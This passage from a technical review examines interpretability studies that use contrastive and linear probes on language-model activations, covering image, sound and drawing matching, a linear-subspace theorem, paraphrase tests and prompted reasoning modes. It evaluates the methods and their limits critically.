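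| ViLBERT-MT | 15.4% | 42.4% | 90.8% |

GloVe nearly matches the best models at finding the right category, so this part of the task needs only the word itself. When the task is to find the exact region, the probe returns the same region for every "cat" in the test, because "cat" always has the same GloVe vector, and that region can be correct only once. GloVe's score of 5.1% on 1,000 words therefore amounts to one success in each of about 51 categories. To reach 12.0%, BERT must use information from the rest of the caption.

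Two further tests support this. As Ilharco and colleagues hid more of the caption from BERT, its score for exact regions fell. With only the object's name left, the score was slightly below GloVe's. Scores were also clearly higher for nouns with an adjective, such as one for colour or size.

The scrambled control shows why the test needs new categories. On the training categories, the probe learned enough of the scrambled matching to find the assigned wrong category 41.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the real matching. On new categories, accuracy fell to 3.0% for the scrambled matching but only to 88.1% for the real one.

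The results also depended on the loss. With BERT base, a probe trained with InfoNCE ranked the correct region first for 12.0% of words, compared with 8.4% for a triplet loss, 6.9% for a loss that used only the cosine similarity of true partners, and 3.0% for mean squared error. The last two losses use no negatives. They penalize a probe only slightly for losing a small difference between two cats, because an average cat vector is already close to both.

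For a human comparison, Ilharco and colleagues asked 17 annotators to choose the matching image region from 100 candidates. The annotators were right 76% of the time, compared with 53% for ViLBERT-MT and 43% for BERT. Since people missed about a quarter, many captions probably fit more than one region. The gap between the annotators and BERT can't be attributed only to visual knowledge that BERT lacks, because the annotators saw the image regions, while the probe had only the detector's vectors and a small network to connect them to the text.

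### Linear maps to sounds and drawings

Ilharco and colleagues used a nonlinear probe. Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, replaced it with two matrices that map text and sound, respectively, into a common space. For each of 100 classes of sound, they gave the language model a phrase such as "the sound of harmonica" and averaged the activations of the tokens that name the source. The positives were recordings of that sound, encoded by a frozen audio model. Their loss, as printed, omits the positive from the sum in the denominator, so it differs slightly from InfoNCE.

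Each class has only one phrase, so the text matrix learns from 70 points, one for each training class. The activations of GPT-2 XL, Ngo and Kim's best language model, have 1,600 dimensions. If the 70 vectors are linearly independent, a matrix of this width can map them to any 70 targets, and accuracy on the training classes was above 97% for most of the language models. Only accuracy on the 30 held-out classes can therefore be evidence that text and sound have a similar structure. For these classes, the probe had to rank the right name in the top three of 144, which happens 2.08% of the time by chance. Most language models scored well above that, and Ngo and Kim also compared them with a control that shuffled the text vectors.

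The probe's successes seem to depend on neighbouring classes. With GPT-2 XL and an audio model trained without labels, the probe put "female speech" in the top three for 93% of recordings, and the closest training classes to female speech in both spaces were male speech, yelling and whispering. The probe often identified the approximate kind of sound but not the exact one. For bass guitar, the correct name was in the top three 78% of the time but came first only 19% of the time. For harmonica, the figures were 23% and 2%.

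Singh and colleagues used the same two-matrix design to test whether learning to answer questions about images changes how a language model represents text. Their texts are short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums from lists of line coordinates. The lines are in random order, so a reader has to work out which ones belong together. Running each program produces an image that matches its text exactly.

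They compared two text models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo, with Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral, the versions their developers extended to handle images. At each of six layers, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a program. DINOv2, an image model trained without text, supplied one vector for each drawing. They trained the probe on 9,600 programs in batches of 256, using a symmetric InfoNCE loss, which measures how well the probe matches each program to its image and each image to its program. At their temperature of 0.5, even a probe that separates all the scenes perfectly has a loss of about 3.6, compared with 5.5 for guessing, so retrieval accuracy is the more informative measure. Chance accuracy is 1 in 256, or 0.4%.

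In the paper's layer-by-layer curves, accuracy was well above chance in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. The models extended to images did no better than the text-only ones. This was also true with real photographs and captions from MS-COCO, and with SigLIP, an image model trained on captions, although SigLIP raised all the scores. Ordinary linear probes that counted the rectangles or trapeziums gave the same result.

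### Random weights as a control

To find out how much of the score came from what the language models had learned, Singh and colleagues gave the models random weights, computed new activations for the same texts, and retrained the probes on them. The probes for the trained models did significantly better. Randomizing the weights removes everything the model learned but keeps the architecture, the tokenization, the text and the averaging. Scrambling the partners instead keeps the trained activations and destroys their relation to the images. Scrambling can reveal a probe that memorises arbitrary matches, but not one that exploits a property of the text that an untrained model would preserve equally well.

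Nikolaou and colleagues proved that randomly initialised models almost surely give different prompts different activations, so the control's activations should still identify the text. Its low score means that a linear map learned from 9,600 examples can't translate that identity into DINOv2's features. The trained models' advantage therefore reflects how they arrange the information, as well as how much of it they keep.

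Still, outperforming random weights doesn't prove that the arrangement is visual. Each program specifies its canvas size and uses four drawing commands per shape. A trained model probably represents numbers and lengths in a more orderly way than an untrained one, and the probe could use this to narrow down the images without any representation of the shapes. The comparison between related models is less affected by this problem because both models receive the same program, which gives the probe the same shortcuts in each case. The extra training on images brought no advantage in that comparison.

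### Why a match identifies the scene

A successful match shows that the text's activation contains information about a particular scene. If the probe picks the right drawing from 256, the projection must distinguish that scene from most of the others, perhaps by the positions, sizes or angles of its shapes, which are facts about the input. The other drawings are negatives, so the loss pushes a program's projection away from their images, even though their programs may require exactly the same steps to interpret.

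A probe can't match scenes accurately using only features that many of them share. For example, consider a probe that uses only the exact numbers of rectangles and trapeziums each program draws. Under the published rules for generating scenes, a batch of 256 contains about 37 different combinations of the two counts. The probe would average one correct choice per combination, so its accuracy would be about 15%. To do better, it would have to use details that distinguish scenes with the same counts.

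The image vector limits what the probe can learn about operations. DINOv2 receives only the finished drawing, so its vector doesn't depend on the language model's procedure. One model might group the lines by comparing endpoints, while another might recognise a familiar pattern of coordinates. If both represent the same scene, the probe should match both to the same image vector. A trace of the procedure therefore helps the probe only if it correlates with the scene.

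The object categories in MS-COCO are a partial exception, since all captions about cats share the category "cat". But a category is still subject matter, and a model can apply many operations to it. A caption model might copy the word "cat", count cats or classify a cat as asleep or awake, and the category probe would succeed in each case.

Singh and colleagues' behavioural tests show that finding visual information in a model's activations doesn't mean the model can use it. The image models counted shapes well from the drawings but did about as badly as the text-only models when given the program. Singh and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce, from the program alone, the hidden states that the original produced from the drawing. Neither model was given the counting task during this training, and the training scenes had at most four shapes. The trained copy usually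 counted better than both the original and the text-only model, even in scenes with up to eight shapes, and its probe scores rose. This suggests that the probes track something useful, though Singh and colleagues note that training on the same type of data may itself raise the scores.

### The invariant-subspace theorem

Training a probe to match activations to images favors details specific to a single input. One could instead match many texts to the same class name, for example both "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and "I went to Paris" to "France". This assumes that the texts and the name share a direction. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture makes such shared directions necessary.

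Their theorem concerns features that a model reads through a linear interface. One such interface is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Another is the OV circuit of an attention head, the product of two matrices that determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. The theorem assumes that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that these interfaces are linear, and that the same weights apply at every position.

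Let h(c) be the activation in context c, where a context is a text together with a position in it, and let f(c) be the value of some feature, such as the country under discussion. Let M be the matrix of the interface. Saurez and colleagues define the feature as communicable if it meets two conditions:

- At least two different contexts have the same value of f.
- There is a fixed vector φ such that φᵀM h(c) = g(f(c)) in every context, where g turns each value of the feature into a number.

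The second condition is meaningful only if g assigns different numbers to different values, which the printed definition doesn't require. With that requirement added, under the theorem, the part of h(c) that matters for the feature lies in the same subspace in every context that expresses the feature.

The proof is short. Write w = Mᵀφ, so that wᵀh(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts have the same value of the feature, then

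wᵀ( h(c₁) − h(c₂) ) = 0

and the two activations differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Now split any activation into a part along w and a remainder:

h(c) = ( wᵀh(c) / |w|² ) w + η(c), with wᵀη(c) = 0

The interface's readout depends only on the first part, which always lies on the line through w. That line is the required subspace because it depends on the feature and the model's weights but not on the context.

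Saurez and colleagues phrase the last step more generally, as the span of all the "relevant" parts, and say that the split into relevant and irrelevant parts is unique. This is true only if the relevant part must lie along w. Otherwise, one could count the whole activation as relevant and set η to zero. That split meets the same conditions, but the resulting "subspace" may fill the entire space.

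With this repair, the theorem is correct, but its assumption already contains most of its conclusion. If one fixed vector reads the feature correctly in every context, then a fixed direction carries the feature. The unembedding matrix adds little restriction. A model has far more tokens than activation dimensions (about 50,000 and 4,000 in the paper's example), so if the matrix has full rank, one can choose φ to produce any w. The second condition then requires only that some linear probe can recover the feature perfectly, even if no part of the model does.

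The theorem also doesn't separate shared computation from input identity. In the earlier worked example, the four arithmetic prompts had the activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The vector w = (0, 1) reads the operation, and w = (1, 0) reads the pair of numbers. Each pair occurs in both an addition and a comparison, so input identity also meets the first condition. The theorem therefore guarantees a context-invariant subspace for the operation and one for the pair of numbers.

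Real models satisfy the second condition only approximately, because they normalise the activation before the unembedding, dividing it by an amount that varies with the context. Saurez and colleagues show that the feature still has a fixed direction under this normalisation, but the value read along that direction varies with the context.

They also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. This network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. The experiment shows that a model can solve a task without making the answer linearly readable. A linear output layer requires only the answer to be linearly readable, so the experiment doesn't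 show that all the intermediate features of an ordinary transformer are.

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* addresses which features become linearly readable, the question the theorem leaves open. It attributes their readability to training on next-token prediction, which favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the general case, the theory identifies a subspace, not the direction of any individual named feature.

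### From a reading direction to a class name

The theorem doesn't give a way to find w. Saurez and colleagues propose taking the direction from the class name. According to their "self-reference property", the activation of the token "France" points in the direction of the France feature, so a researcher could look for the feature in other texts without labelled examples.

The theorem alone does not establish this. Its proof assumes that the feature has only one direction and that "France" expresses it so strongly that everything else in the activation is small. It also assumes that the direction that reads a feature is the same as the direction along which the model writes it, but these can differ. Suppose a model writes feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8). To read A without interference from B, the reading direction w must be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). One such w is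 (1, −0.75), which is about 37 degrees from the direction of A. If the same two dimensions also contain a third independent feature, generally no w can read A and ignore both of the others.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models in general. When a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the activations can be a linear mixture of concepts that no linear probe can recover. Separating those concepts takes sparse nonlinear inference. The theorem's second condition then fails, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

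The word "Apple" is a problem for the strict form of the self-reference property, because its activation can't be proportional to the different directions for the fruit and the company. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the token contains both meanings. When they combined their fruit and company data, a single "Apple" class gave 69% accuracy, and separate "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple" classes gave 65.7%. This fits the weaker claim that a class name contains the feature's direction along with others.

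A direct test also supports the weaker claim. For each attention head in LLaMA3-8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the activation of a class name with the average activation of texts that described the class without naming it. The name's activation was more similar to the average for its own class than to those for the other classes in 97.6% of heads for animals, 91.5% for countries, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters.

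### A contrastive probe trained only on names

To sharpen these directions, Saurez and colleagues train a matrix W on the output of a single attention head. Let hₖ be the activation for the name of class k, and let cₖ be a stored prototype for the same class, which also comes from its name. The loss is

L = −Σₖ log [ exp((W hₖ)ᵀcₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp((W hₖ)ᵀcⱼ/τ) ]

This training objective has the form of InfoNCE. The positive for "France" is France's own prototype, and the negatives are the prototypes of the other countries. No description such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" appears in training, so the probe does not learn to link descriptions to names from the training pairs, and that link must already exist in the model. In the test, W transforms both the description and the class names, and the prediction is the class name with the largest projection.

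A low training loss tells us almost nothing here. A task has between four and six classes, and if their activations are linearly independent, some W can separate them as well as we like, even if the names are random words. The gradient also shows how little the probe can explore:

∂L/∂W = −(1/τ) Σₖ ( cₖ − Σⱼ pₖⱼcⱼ ) hₖᵀ

where pₖⱼ is the probability that the probe gives to prototype j for name k. Every term ends in hₖᵀ, so a step of ordinary gradient descent changes how W treats a new activation x only through the products hₖᵀx. If x is perpendicular to all the class names, training has no effect on W x. Contrastive training therefore doesn't search the activations for an unknown subspace. The names fix at most six directions in advance, and training adjusts how W combines them, in particular by reducing what the names have in common, such as the fact that they are all countries.

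Saurez and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with 39 to 60 texts per class. Their untrained zero-shot method subtracts the average of the class names before comparing directions. The last column of the table shows how well LLaMA3-8B itself did when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the class names after each text.

| Task | Chance | Zero-shot | Contrastive | Sparse autoencoder | Model's own answer |
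|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 16.7% | 84.2% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 99.7% |
| Countries | 20.0% | 83.0% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 79.5% |
| Cartoon characters | 16.7% | 54.5% | 61.3% | 54.3% | 42.0% |
| Authors | 16.7% | 63.0% | 75.1% | 70.3% | 68.8% |
| Languages | 16.7% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Emotions | 16.7% | 52.4% | 53.5% | 38.3% | 68.4% |
| Fruits | 25.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 49.0% |
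| Companies | 25.0% | 80.3% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 88.5% |

The contrastive probe averages 75.8% over the eight tasks, and the zero-shot method averages 70.7%. The contrastive probe is better in 25 of 32 comparisons when the other three models (Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 Small) are included, but it is worse for languages in all four models. Most of the accuracy can therefore be reached using the class names without contrastive training, which usually adds a few points.

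Saurez and colleagues left out supervised probes, which are trained on labelled texts, because they tended to overfit. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the readable information the contrastive probe recovers. A regularised supervised probe, tested on held-out texts, would have given a useful upper reference.

Each score also comes from the best single attention head, and choosing that head requires labelled texts even though training W does not. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of texts for this choice. If all 1,024 heads in LLaMA3-8B guessed at random on 300 quotations from six authors, the best would score about 24%, far below the actual 75.1%. But the contrastive probe's 21.8% for authors on GPT-2 Small could plausibly be luck, since the best of that model's 144 heads would reach about 22% by guessing.

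The paper also describes its data in two different ways. According to the main text, the examples are implicit descriptions that never mention the class. According to the appendix, the animal data are species names sorted into groups such as mammals and birds, and the country data are countries sorted by continent. Matching "dog" to "mammal" tests knowledge of categories, which is easier than working out the answer from a description.

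In a smaller test of new classes, the researchers trained W on the odd-numbered months and applied it to the even-numbered ones. In a two-dimensional plot, texts about the even-numbered months clustered around the right names. This resembles the results for held-out categories in the image and sound experiments, though a plot is weaker evidence than a retrieval score. Months also form a regular sequence, so directions learned from January and March may well help to place February.

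The evidence for a shared direction comes mainly from the tests on descriptions, which could have failed, and less from the theorem, which assumes that a linear readout works. The class-name probe finds something more general than the identity of a text, since differently worded descriptions match the same name. These descriptions share an answer or a topic. One might lead the model to recall a landmark and another a river, and both would match the right country.

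The same method could use "addition" and "comparison" as class names and arithmetic prompts as the texts. If "47 + 25 =" matched "addition", the model's activation for the prompt would share something with its representation of that word. But recognising the plus sign would be enough to produce this match, however the model then computed 72. Saurez and colleagues' theorem also covers only information that passes through linear interfaces. They note that features involved in nonlinear gating, such as the selection of which tokens an attention head reads, may not be invariant. Addition requires this kind of selection to pick out the two numbers, so the theorem may not cover an essential part of the operation.

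## Paraphrases and the pull of shared words

Paraphrases are a natural choice of positive pair for a probe meant to find meaning, because they keep the meaning of a sentence and change the wording. However, most paraphrases share more words than random sentences do, so the probe can usually find the right partner by matching words, without using the meaning.

### A worked triplet

The anchor sentence is "The teacher praised the student after class". The table gives the cosine similarity between its word counts and those of three other sentences. A probe that recorded only the words would compute these same similarities.

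| | Sentence | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase | After class, the teacher complimented the student | 0.89 |
| Distant paraphrase | When the lesson ended, the pupil got a compliment from her instructor | 0.36 |
| Reordered sentence | The student praised the teacher after class | 1.00 |

Suppose there is one negative and the temperature is 0.5, so guessing gives an InfoNCE loss of log 2 = 0.69. With the close paraphrase as the positive and an unrelated sentence that shares no words as the negative, the word counter has a loss of 0.16. Using the distant paraphrase instead doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the one word it shares with the anchor, "the", is enough to lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.40 against the same negative.

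When the distant paraphrase competes with the reordered sentence, which is a hard negative, the word counter now gives the wrong candidate the higher score. Its loss is log(1 + e^((1 − 0.36)/0.5)) = 1.53. To get a lower loss, a probe has to represent who praised whom.

### How long words stay readable

A probe can match words only if the activations still record them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this in 25 models and six languages. The study trained probes at each layer to predict a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as the past tense. The table shows how often a linear probe predicted the right English lexeme, by relative layer depth.

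| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6% | 82.7% | 73.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |
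| Llama-3-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

In the three largest models, a linear probe still identified the lexeme for about three words in four at the last layer. Accuracy on inflection was about 90% or higher at every depth. The lexeme task is harder because it has far more possible answers, so the two declines aren't directly comparable.

Part of the decline also comes from a change in how the model encodes lexemes. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe identified 61% of lexemes, while a small nonlinear probe identified 90%.

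Li and Subramani also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task with random labels. Llama-3-8B's selectivity at half depth was 14.6 points, so the probe got about 65% of the random labels right. They take low selectivity as a sign that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy on lexemes. Those correlations are the main concern for a contrastive probe, and the 65% on random labels shows that the word form is still readable halfway through the model.

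*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for exact tokens. In the models tested, linear probes identified the input token easily in the early layers and least well around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

They also ran triplets like the one above through Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and through two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. Embedding models have extra training that places texts with similar meanings close together. A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, so the success rate would be one third if the distances were random.

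Shared words caused errors at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network and some difference in the second. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, a set of 125,000 triplets about facts, but a model can easily pass that test by matching a name. In one triplet, for example, the anchor and the paraphrase are both about Justin Fleming's origins, and the distractor is about Andrew Durante's.

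SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 triplets of image captions, is harder. One anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", and its distractor swaps the spoon and the cupcake. The embedding models did best when the distractor changed the main object, and struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as inside versus outside. Training a whole model to match meanings therefore doesn't remove the pull of shared words, which makes it less likely that training one small matrix on a frozen model would.

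Failures were most common around the middle layers, where individual tokens were hardest to identify. These findings are compatible because the triplet test measures the balance between wording and meaning. A layer with a weak record of the words can still fail if it represents the meaning badly, and Rizwan and colleagues found that the middle layers also did poorly on many standard tests of meaning.

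Shared words also distort the results of tools built on these similarities. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing the activations of its tokens with those of another text. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reused a document's words without summarising it, and BERTScore rated them at least as highly as the real summaries in 64% of cases.

### Matching altered copies of a prompt

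In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used InfoNCE to measure how well activations at each layer of frozen models withstand typing errors. They made two damaged copies of each prompt by splitting words and by inserting, deleting, swapping and replacing characters. One copy of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" began "The quDUk b rown fox wEmps". At each layer, the two copies of a prompt are partners, and copies of other prompts are the negatives. Skean and colleagues interpreted a low loss as strong invariance, meaning that the damage hardly affects the representation.

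But a low loss requires more than invariance. A layer that gave every prompt the same vector would be perfectly invariant, but its loss would be no better than guessing. The vectors for different prompts must also be far apart, so a layer scores well by distinguishing individual prompts. With eight operations and 1,024 candidates, a layer that kept only the operation could not get its loss below the 4.86 calculated earlier, while a layer that identified each prompt could get close to zero.

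The paper's theory supports this reading. Skean and colleagues apply the mutual-information bound of van den Oord and colleagues to the input and its representation, so a low loss guarantees that the layer holds a lot of information about which input it received. That information could be the meaning or a few undamaged words. Both copies of the fox sentence, for example, still contain "fox" and "dog".

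Across the layers of Pythia-410M, the InfoNCE measure was strongly associated with the average score on text-embedding tasks such as classification and clustering. The main measure of association, distance correlation, doesn't show direction, but the rank correlations for InfoNCE were positive. If the plotted quantity is the loss itself, the layers that were worse at matching damaged copies did better on the tasks, so a low loss doesn't always indicate a better layer.

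The two studies disagree about the middle layers. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average, with performance often peaking near half depth. Rizwan and colleagues found that performance dipped between 40% and 60% of depth and was best in later layers. The studies mostly used different models, but both found that the last layer is often not the best. A researcher who trains a probe on paraphrases should therefore compare several layers on held-out triplets.

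### Encoding two sentences separately or together

When a model's activations fail the triplet test, the model may have represented each sentence's meaning poorly, or it may compare two meanings only when it reads both sentences together. Deng (2026), an independent researcher, argues for the second explanation in the preprint *Computation Over Geometry*.

The main data come from PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs in which even the non-paraphrases share most of their words. Deng sampled the pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had nearly the same word overlap. Scores are AUROC values for telling the two kinds of pair apart, where 0.5 is chance. In English, word overlap alone scored between about 0.47 and 0.55.

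Deng scored the same pairs in four ways, always using last-token activations from a frozen model:

- The cosine similarity of the two sentences, encoded separately.
- A linear probe on the products and absolute differences of the two vectors' coordinates, after a PCA step.
- "Late fusion", a linear probe on the two separate vectors joined end to end.
- A "joint" probe, which is also linear but reads a single activation, taken after the model has processed both sentences in one prompt.

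The prompt for the joint probe labels the sentences A and B and asks no question. As a control, Deng replaced sentence B with one from another pair. The table shows each model at the layer where the joint probe did best.

| Model | Cosine | Products and differences | Late fusion | Joint | Joint, wrong partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.493 | 0.938 | 0.473 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.541 | 0.950 | 0.496 |
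| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.556 | 0.572 | 0.483 | 0.941 | 0.520 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.553 | 0.563 | 0.508 | 0.915 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.530 | 0.514 | 0.473 | 0.897 | 0.542 |
| Phi-2 | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.524 | 0.893 | 0.520 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.521 | 0.566 | 0.513 | 0.756 | 0.457 |

Choosing the layer on separate development data changed the joint scores by at most 0.011. The control rules out the possibility that the probe merely detects the prompt's format or something about sentence B alone. Deng found the same gap in models with other architectures, including DeBERTa (0.92) and Flan-T5 (0.95). Specialised sentence encoders, which process each sentence separately, mostly scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best scored 0.70.

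In another control, Deng replaced the content words with nonsense words. The joint probe stayed ahead of late fusion, and the scores with wrong partners stayed near chance, though Deng gives no figures for this test. The joint probe therefore doesn't depend on familiar words or remembered facts. But it may detect only whether two sentences arrange their words in equivalent ways, which is narrower than whether they mean the same thing.

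Late fusion, a linear probe on joined vectors, can't detect a match, although Deng treats it as the upper bound on what can be read from two separate vectors. Suppose each sentence's activation is 1 if the teacher does the praising and −1 if the student does. For two sentences x and y, late fusion computes ax + by. Matching pairs score a + b or −a − b, and mismatched pairs score a − b or b − a. Both kinds average zero, and no choice of a and b ranks matches above mismatches. The product xy separates them perfectly. Late fusion would therefore score near chance even if both vectors encoded the meaning clearly, so the probe on products and differences is the fairer comparison.

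Deng's results on duplicate questions from the website Quora support this. Late fusion scored 0.72 to 0.77, which Deng attributes to the questions' shared subjects. But a sum of two separate scores can't reflect whether the questions share a subject, so some questions must have partly predicted the answer on their own. When Deng balanced the data so that each first question appeared once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate, late fusion fell to between 0.55 and 0.60. The joint probe also fell, from 0.88–0.91 to 0.80–0.83, but still scored well above late fusion.

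### The result with 49,000 pairs

More flexible readers can recover part of the relation from separate encodings. Deng trained a small transformer that reads the frozen activations of every token in both sentences and can compare any two. With up to 20,000 training pairs, the transformer scored between 0.46 and 0.58. With all 49,000, it reached 0.68 to 0.70 on four models and 0.87 on Qwen2.5-14B. A nonlinear network on one vector per sentence reached 0.72 to 0.75, while late fusion stayed at or below 0.58. The joint probe reached 0.90 to 0.95 with only about 1,200 pairs.

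The separate activations therefore contain at least some of the necessary information. We would expect this from the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, since activations that identify both sentences determine, in principle, whether the sentences are paraphrases. Working that out takes further computation, which the language model does when it reads the sentences together, but which an outside reader has to learn almost from scratch. Deng makes the same distinction, and claims only that the relation is hard for trained readers to access, not that the information is absent.

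Changing the encoder's weights also helps. After training on PAWS-X, three sentence encoders scored 0.87 to 0.93 on separately encoded pairs. On the Quora questions, however, they did worse than before, with one falling from 0.829 to 0.693. Their correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity also fell, from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61. They had learned what distinguishes pairs in PAWS-X but had become worse at measuring similarity in general.

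A model that reads both texts together doesn't always succeed either. Rerankers do this, scoring a pair of texts in one pass, usually to sort search results. The best of the six that Deng tested scored 0.94, but two trained to judge whether a passage answers a search query scored about 0.55.

### Relations between texts and operations within them

A contrastive probe encodes its two texts separately, so it may miss a relation that the model works out only when it reads them together. Deng's results make this plausible but don't prove it, because none of the reported tests uses the same score as a contrastive probe. With dot products, that score is

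(Wx)·(Wy) = xᵀWᵀWy

which can combine any coordinate of x with any coordinate of y. Deng's probe on products and differences compares each coordinate only with its counterpart. A trained W might therefore do better, and a direct test would train one on the same pairs, with the overlap-matched non-paraphrases as hard negatives.

The difficulty doesn't apply to every shared computation. In "47 + 25 =", both numbers are in the same prompt, so the model can combine them before the probe takes its activation. A probe that pairs this prompt with "38 + 16 =" is meant to detect traces of an operation the model carried out separately in each. Deng's problem would arise if the probe had to detect a relation between the prompts, such as whether two differently worded problems have the same answer.

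For such relations, one could put both texts in one prompt and treat the resulting activation as a single item. The positive for one paraphrase pair would be a different paraphrase pair, and the negatives would be pairs with similar word overlap but different meanings. Some of Deng's results suggest that paraphrase pairs share a direction. A joint probe trained on English PAWS-X scored 0.745 to 0.818 on Chinese pairs without retraining, and 0.72 to 0.75 on the Quora questions.

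Deng limits the claims to PAWS-style paraphrases with matched word overlap. Ordinary paraphrases, which may differ in emphasis, detail or tone, could give different results. Deng also notes that the joint scores vary between architectures. The test sets for the joint probes were small, with 150 to 500 pairs each.

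## Ways of reasoning, tested on unseen topics

A researcher who wants to find shared computation can also keep the topic fixed and change how the model is told to reason about it. The 2026 LessWrong post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* did this with Llama 3.2 3B, then tested whether the model's internal states revealed the way of reasoning on topics outside the training set. The post is unreviewed and covers one small model with small samples. It also uses summary features, such as statistics of the model's attention, instead of raw activations, so the results give little direct evidence about subspaces of the residual stream.

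### Five prompted modes

In the main experiment, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) told the model to reason in one of five modes: linear, analogical, socratic, contrastive or dialectical. The user's message gave a simple topic, such as how to ride a bike or why the sky is blue. The author ran every topic in all five modes and required flowing paragraphs, so that headings and lists wouldn't reveal the mode.

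This format control addresses a problem in an earlier run, which used modes such as "structured" and "pedagogical". A classifier identified the mode from internal features 93% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 identified it 91% of the time from the finished text alone, so most of the signal was visible in the text.

The features come in four groups:

- Output statistics, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
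- Attention patterns, which describe how information moves between tokens.
- Changes in the key–value cache as the text grows. The cache stores the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens.
- The residual stream, compressed with PCA.

With the format control, the classifier that used internal features scored about 70%, where chance is 20%. On average, this was barely better than the 68% scored by a classifier that used only word counts, weighted towards distinctive words.

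The author's case depends on differences between modes. For socratic texts, the internal features scored about 65%, word counts 45% and Claude 28%. For contrastive texts, word counts scored higher than the internal features, 95% to 60%, largely because of phrases such as "however" and "in contrast". Claude judged 12 of 18 socratic texts to be linear, and the author suggests that the model was planning questions internally while writing plain exposition. But with only 18 texts, each one accounts for 5.6 percentage points, and socratic was the mode with the widest gap.

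### Linear and nonlinear projections

The author next trained what the post calls a contrastive projection. The post doesn't name the loss or the pairing rule, and the author doesn't appear to have published the code. The obvious positive pairs would be texts in the same mode on different topics, but we can't assume the author used them, or that the loss was InfoNCE.

Two measures describe the result. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is how often a text gets the right label when it takes the most common label among the texts closest to it. The silhouette measures how well whole groups separate. If a is a text's average distance to the other texts in its own mode, and b is its average distance to the texts in the nearest other mode, its silhouette is

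s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The overall score is the average over all texts. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, near 0 when they overlap, and negative when texts tend to be closer to another mode than to their own.

Linear projections gave a negative silhouette. A small nonlinear network raised the silhouette from near zero to 0.18 and reached 63% nearest-neighbour accuracy. At 0.18, a text is roughly 22% further from the nearest other mode than from its own, so the groups still overlap heavily. Using only the 366 attention and cache features, about a fifth of the total, raised the accuracy to 73%.

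The author concludes that the modes lie on a curved surface that linear maps can't unfold. This could happen if, for example, one feature were −2 for two socratic texts, 2 for two others, and 0 for every linear text. A socratic text at −2 would then be 2.67 away on average from the other three socratic texts but only 2 from the linear ones, giving it a silhouette of −0.25. Rescaling the feature wouldn't change this, but squaring it would move all the socratic texts to 4 and leave the linear ones at 0, raising the silhouette to 1.

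Overfitting could also produce this contrast. Judging by the scores for individual modes, there were about 20 texts per mode, or 100 in all, with some 1,800 features each. With so many features, a linear map can usually fit the training texts perfectly and still fail on new ones. The nonlinear network could overfit too, but its settings may have limited this better. The experiment can't show that curvature made the difference without using the same loss and features for both maps and tuning them comparably.

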